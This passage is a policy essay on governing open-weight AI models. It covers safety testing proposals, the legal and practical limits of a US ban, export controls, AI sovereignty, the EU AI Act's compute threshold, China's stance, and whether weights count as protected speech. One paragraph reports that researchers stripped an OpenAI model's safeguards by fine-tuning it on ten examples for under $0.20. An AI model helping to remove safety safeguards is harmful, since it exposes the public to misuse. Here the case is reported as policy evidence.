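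They also describe the main obstacle to their plan, which is the lack of a common standard. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If ten developers could each build such a model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. Developers aren't really independent, since one company's restraint or release may encourage others to do the same. But a voluntary system still fails if its least careful member releases the model.

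A legal requirement would be stronger. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, supports mandatory safety testing for all models, domestic or foreign, as does Dario Amodei. Critics doubt that open models could survive such a requirement. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The objection has some force, because every existing open-weight model would fail a test that required safeguards nobody can remove. Most would pass a test of how much harm they could do without their safeguards.

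In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) would rather have the US make developing safer open models a national priority. Legitimate businesses might well switch to them. But attackers will choose whichever model is most useful for attacks, so a safer model helps only to the extent that it improves defences.

### What a ban could reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it, which depends on who would have to comply and what they would have to stop doing.

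The US could probably stop its own large developers from publishing weights, unless the courts intervened, but it has never tried. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, an export rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and officials began withdrawing the rule that May. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, an American ban on publishing would leave them available. An article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's.

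Stopping Americans from downloading Chinese models would be much harder. The administration threatened in July to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to a listed company. Stout points out that this wouldn't stop an American from downloading the company's model. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software either. The president's emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and courts used that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

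Opponents also doubt that a ban would do more good than harm. An Atlantic Council article argues that the government should "regulate conduct, not code", because American startups and scientists rely on open models. Brookings compares a ban with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. The comparison is fair on economic harm, but it leaves out the risk that someone could download an open model and use it to hack into a bank.

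Gomes makes a different objection, that restrictions displace risk instead of reducing it. He argues that if companies and governments can't get open models legally, they will use unapproved tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody monitors. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024–2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

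Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions increase the danger. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model openly, and after a ban 900 stop and 100 continue in secret. Use has fallen by 90%, but if the dangerous users are all among the 100, the ban has only hidden them. We can't tell from the survey or the smuggling case which users would stop. Gomes is more convincing when he argues that restrictions work better alongside a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored computers, since people with nothing to hide would then have little reason to evade the restrictions.

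He also points out that closed models share some of this weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could change its service afterwards, while a developer can't change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Countries that can't build their own

Restrictions by the US or China would affect other countries. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses the effect on those countries' AI sovereignty, meaning their ability to use AI without another country's permission. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. For a country without them, a small open model on ordinary servers may be the only AI that no foreign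 company can switch off.

The fear of being switched off became more realistic in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models. The government later reversed the decision, but a Lawfare article from July argues that it had already damaged users' trust in American companies worldwide. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

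Chinese models may create a different dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares them with the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world, because Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products around them. This dependence is a risk for a country that builds its public services on one supplier's cloud. The country is still less dependent than if it rented a closed model, because it keeps the weights if it falls out with the supplier.

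### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation that other developers must provide, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

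The threshold may miss some strong models because large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of training tokens. A model that used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model individually.

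The law also has a gap after a model is released. Gomes notes that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large, but removing safeguards takes very little computing. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

China's government has the most direct control over the leading open models, because it can order their developers not to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance development and security. Chinese regulations on generative AI call for "equal emphasis on development and security". On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness", but his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.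 Webster therefore thinks an Atlantic Council analysis was too simple in describing the spread of Chinese open models as explicit state policy.

So far the Chinese government has let open-weight releases continue. They attract investors and goodwill, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and help developers that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop the releases, since China already identifies people online and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

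If the Chinese government restricted the release of open models, the supply of strong ones would shrink quickly, so the independence that supporters value currently depends on that government's permission. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore limit new releases far more effectively than either could alone. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) calls open-weight governance an unusually promising subject for cooperation, and cites reports that misuse of open-source tools was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

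### Are weights speech?

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a court challenge. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

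Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for a restriction and that nothing milder would work. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees, so its answer isn't really one human communicating with another. The article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

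The earlier code cases don't settle whether model weights count as speech. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned source code that programmers read, and nobody can read weights that way. Under the Third Circuit's 2026 gun-file ruling, a publisher has to show that people use the code to express ideas. A laboratory that published weights along with its data and methods, so that other researchers could study them, might show this more easily than a company that published a hacking tool. Even if weights count as speech, *Corley* suggests that the government could still restrict them for what they do.

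*Bernstein* is more useful on how to design a licence, although the opinion no longer has legal force. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no real check by the courts. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would make the scheme slower and more expensive to run, but more likely to survive a court challenge.

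The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Chinese developer such as Z.ai probably couldn't itself challenge an American ban on its models. Americans who wanted the models might be able to, since the Court ruled in 1965 that the government couldn't require people to request delivery of foreign political mail. In 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. A model running on an American's own computer needn't send any data to China, so the government would need another reason to ban it.

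Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulate open-weight AI. Dean Ball, who wants AI to have strong constitutional protection, doesn't think supporters can rely on the slogan that code is speech. Ball urged them, in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, to look for people outside the AI labs who could bring a good test case.
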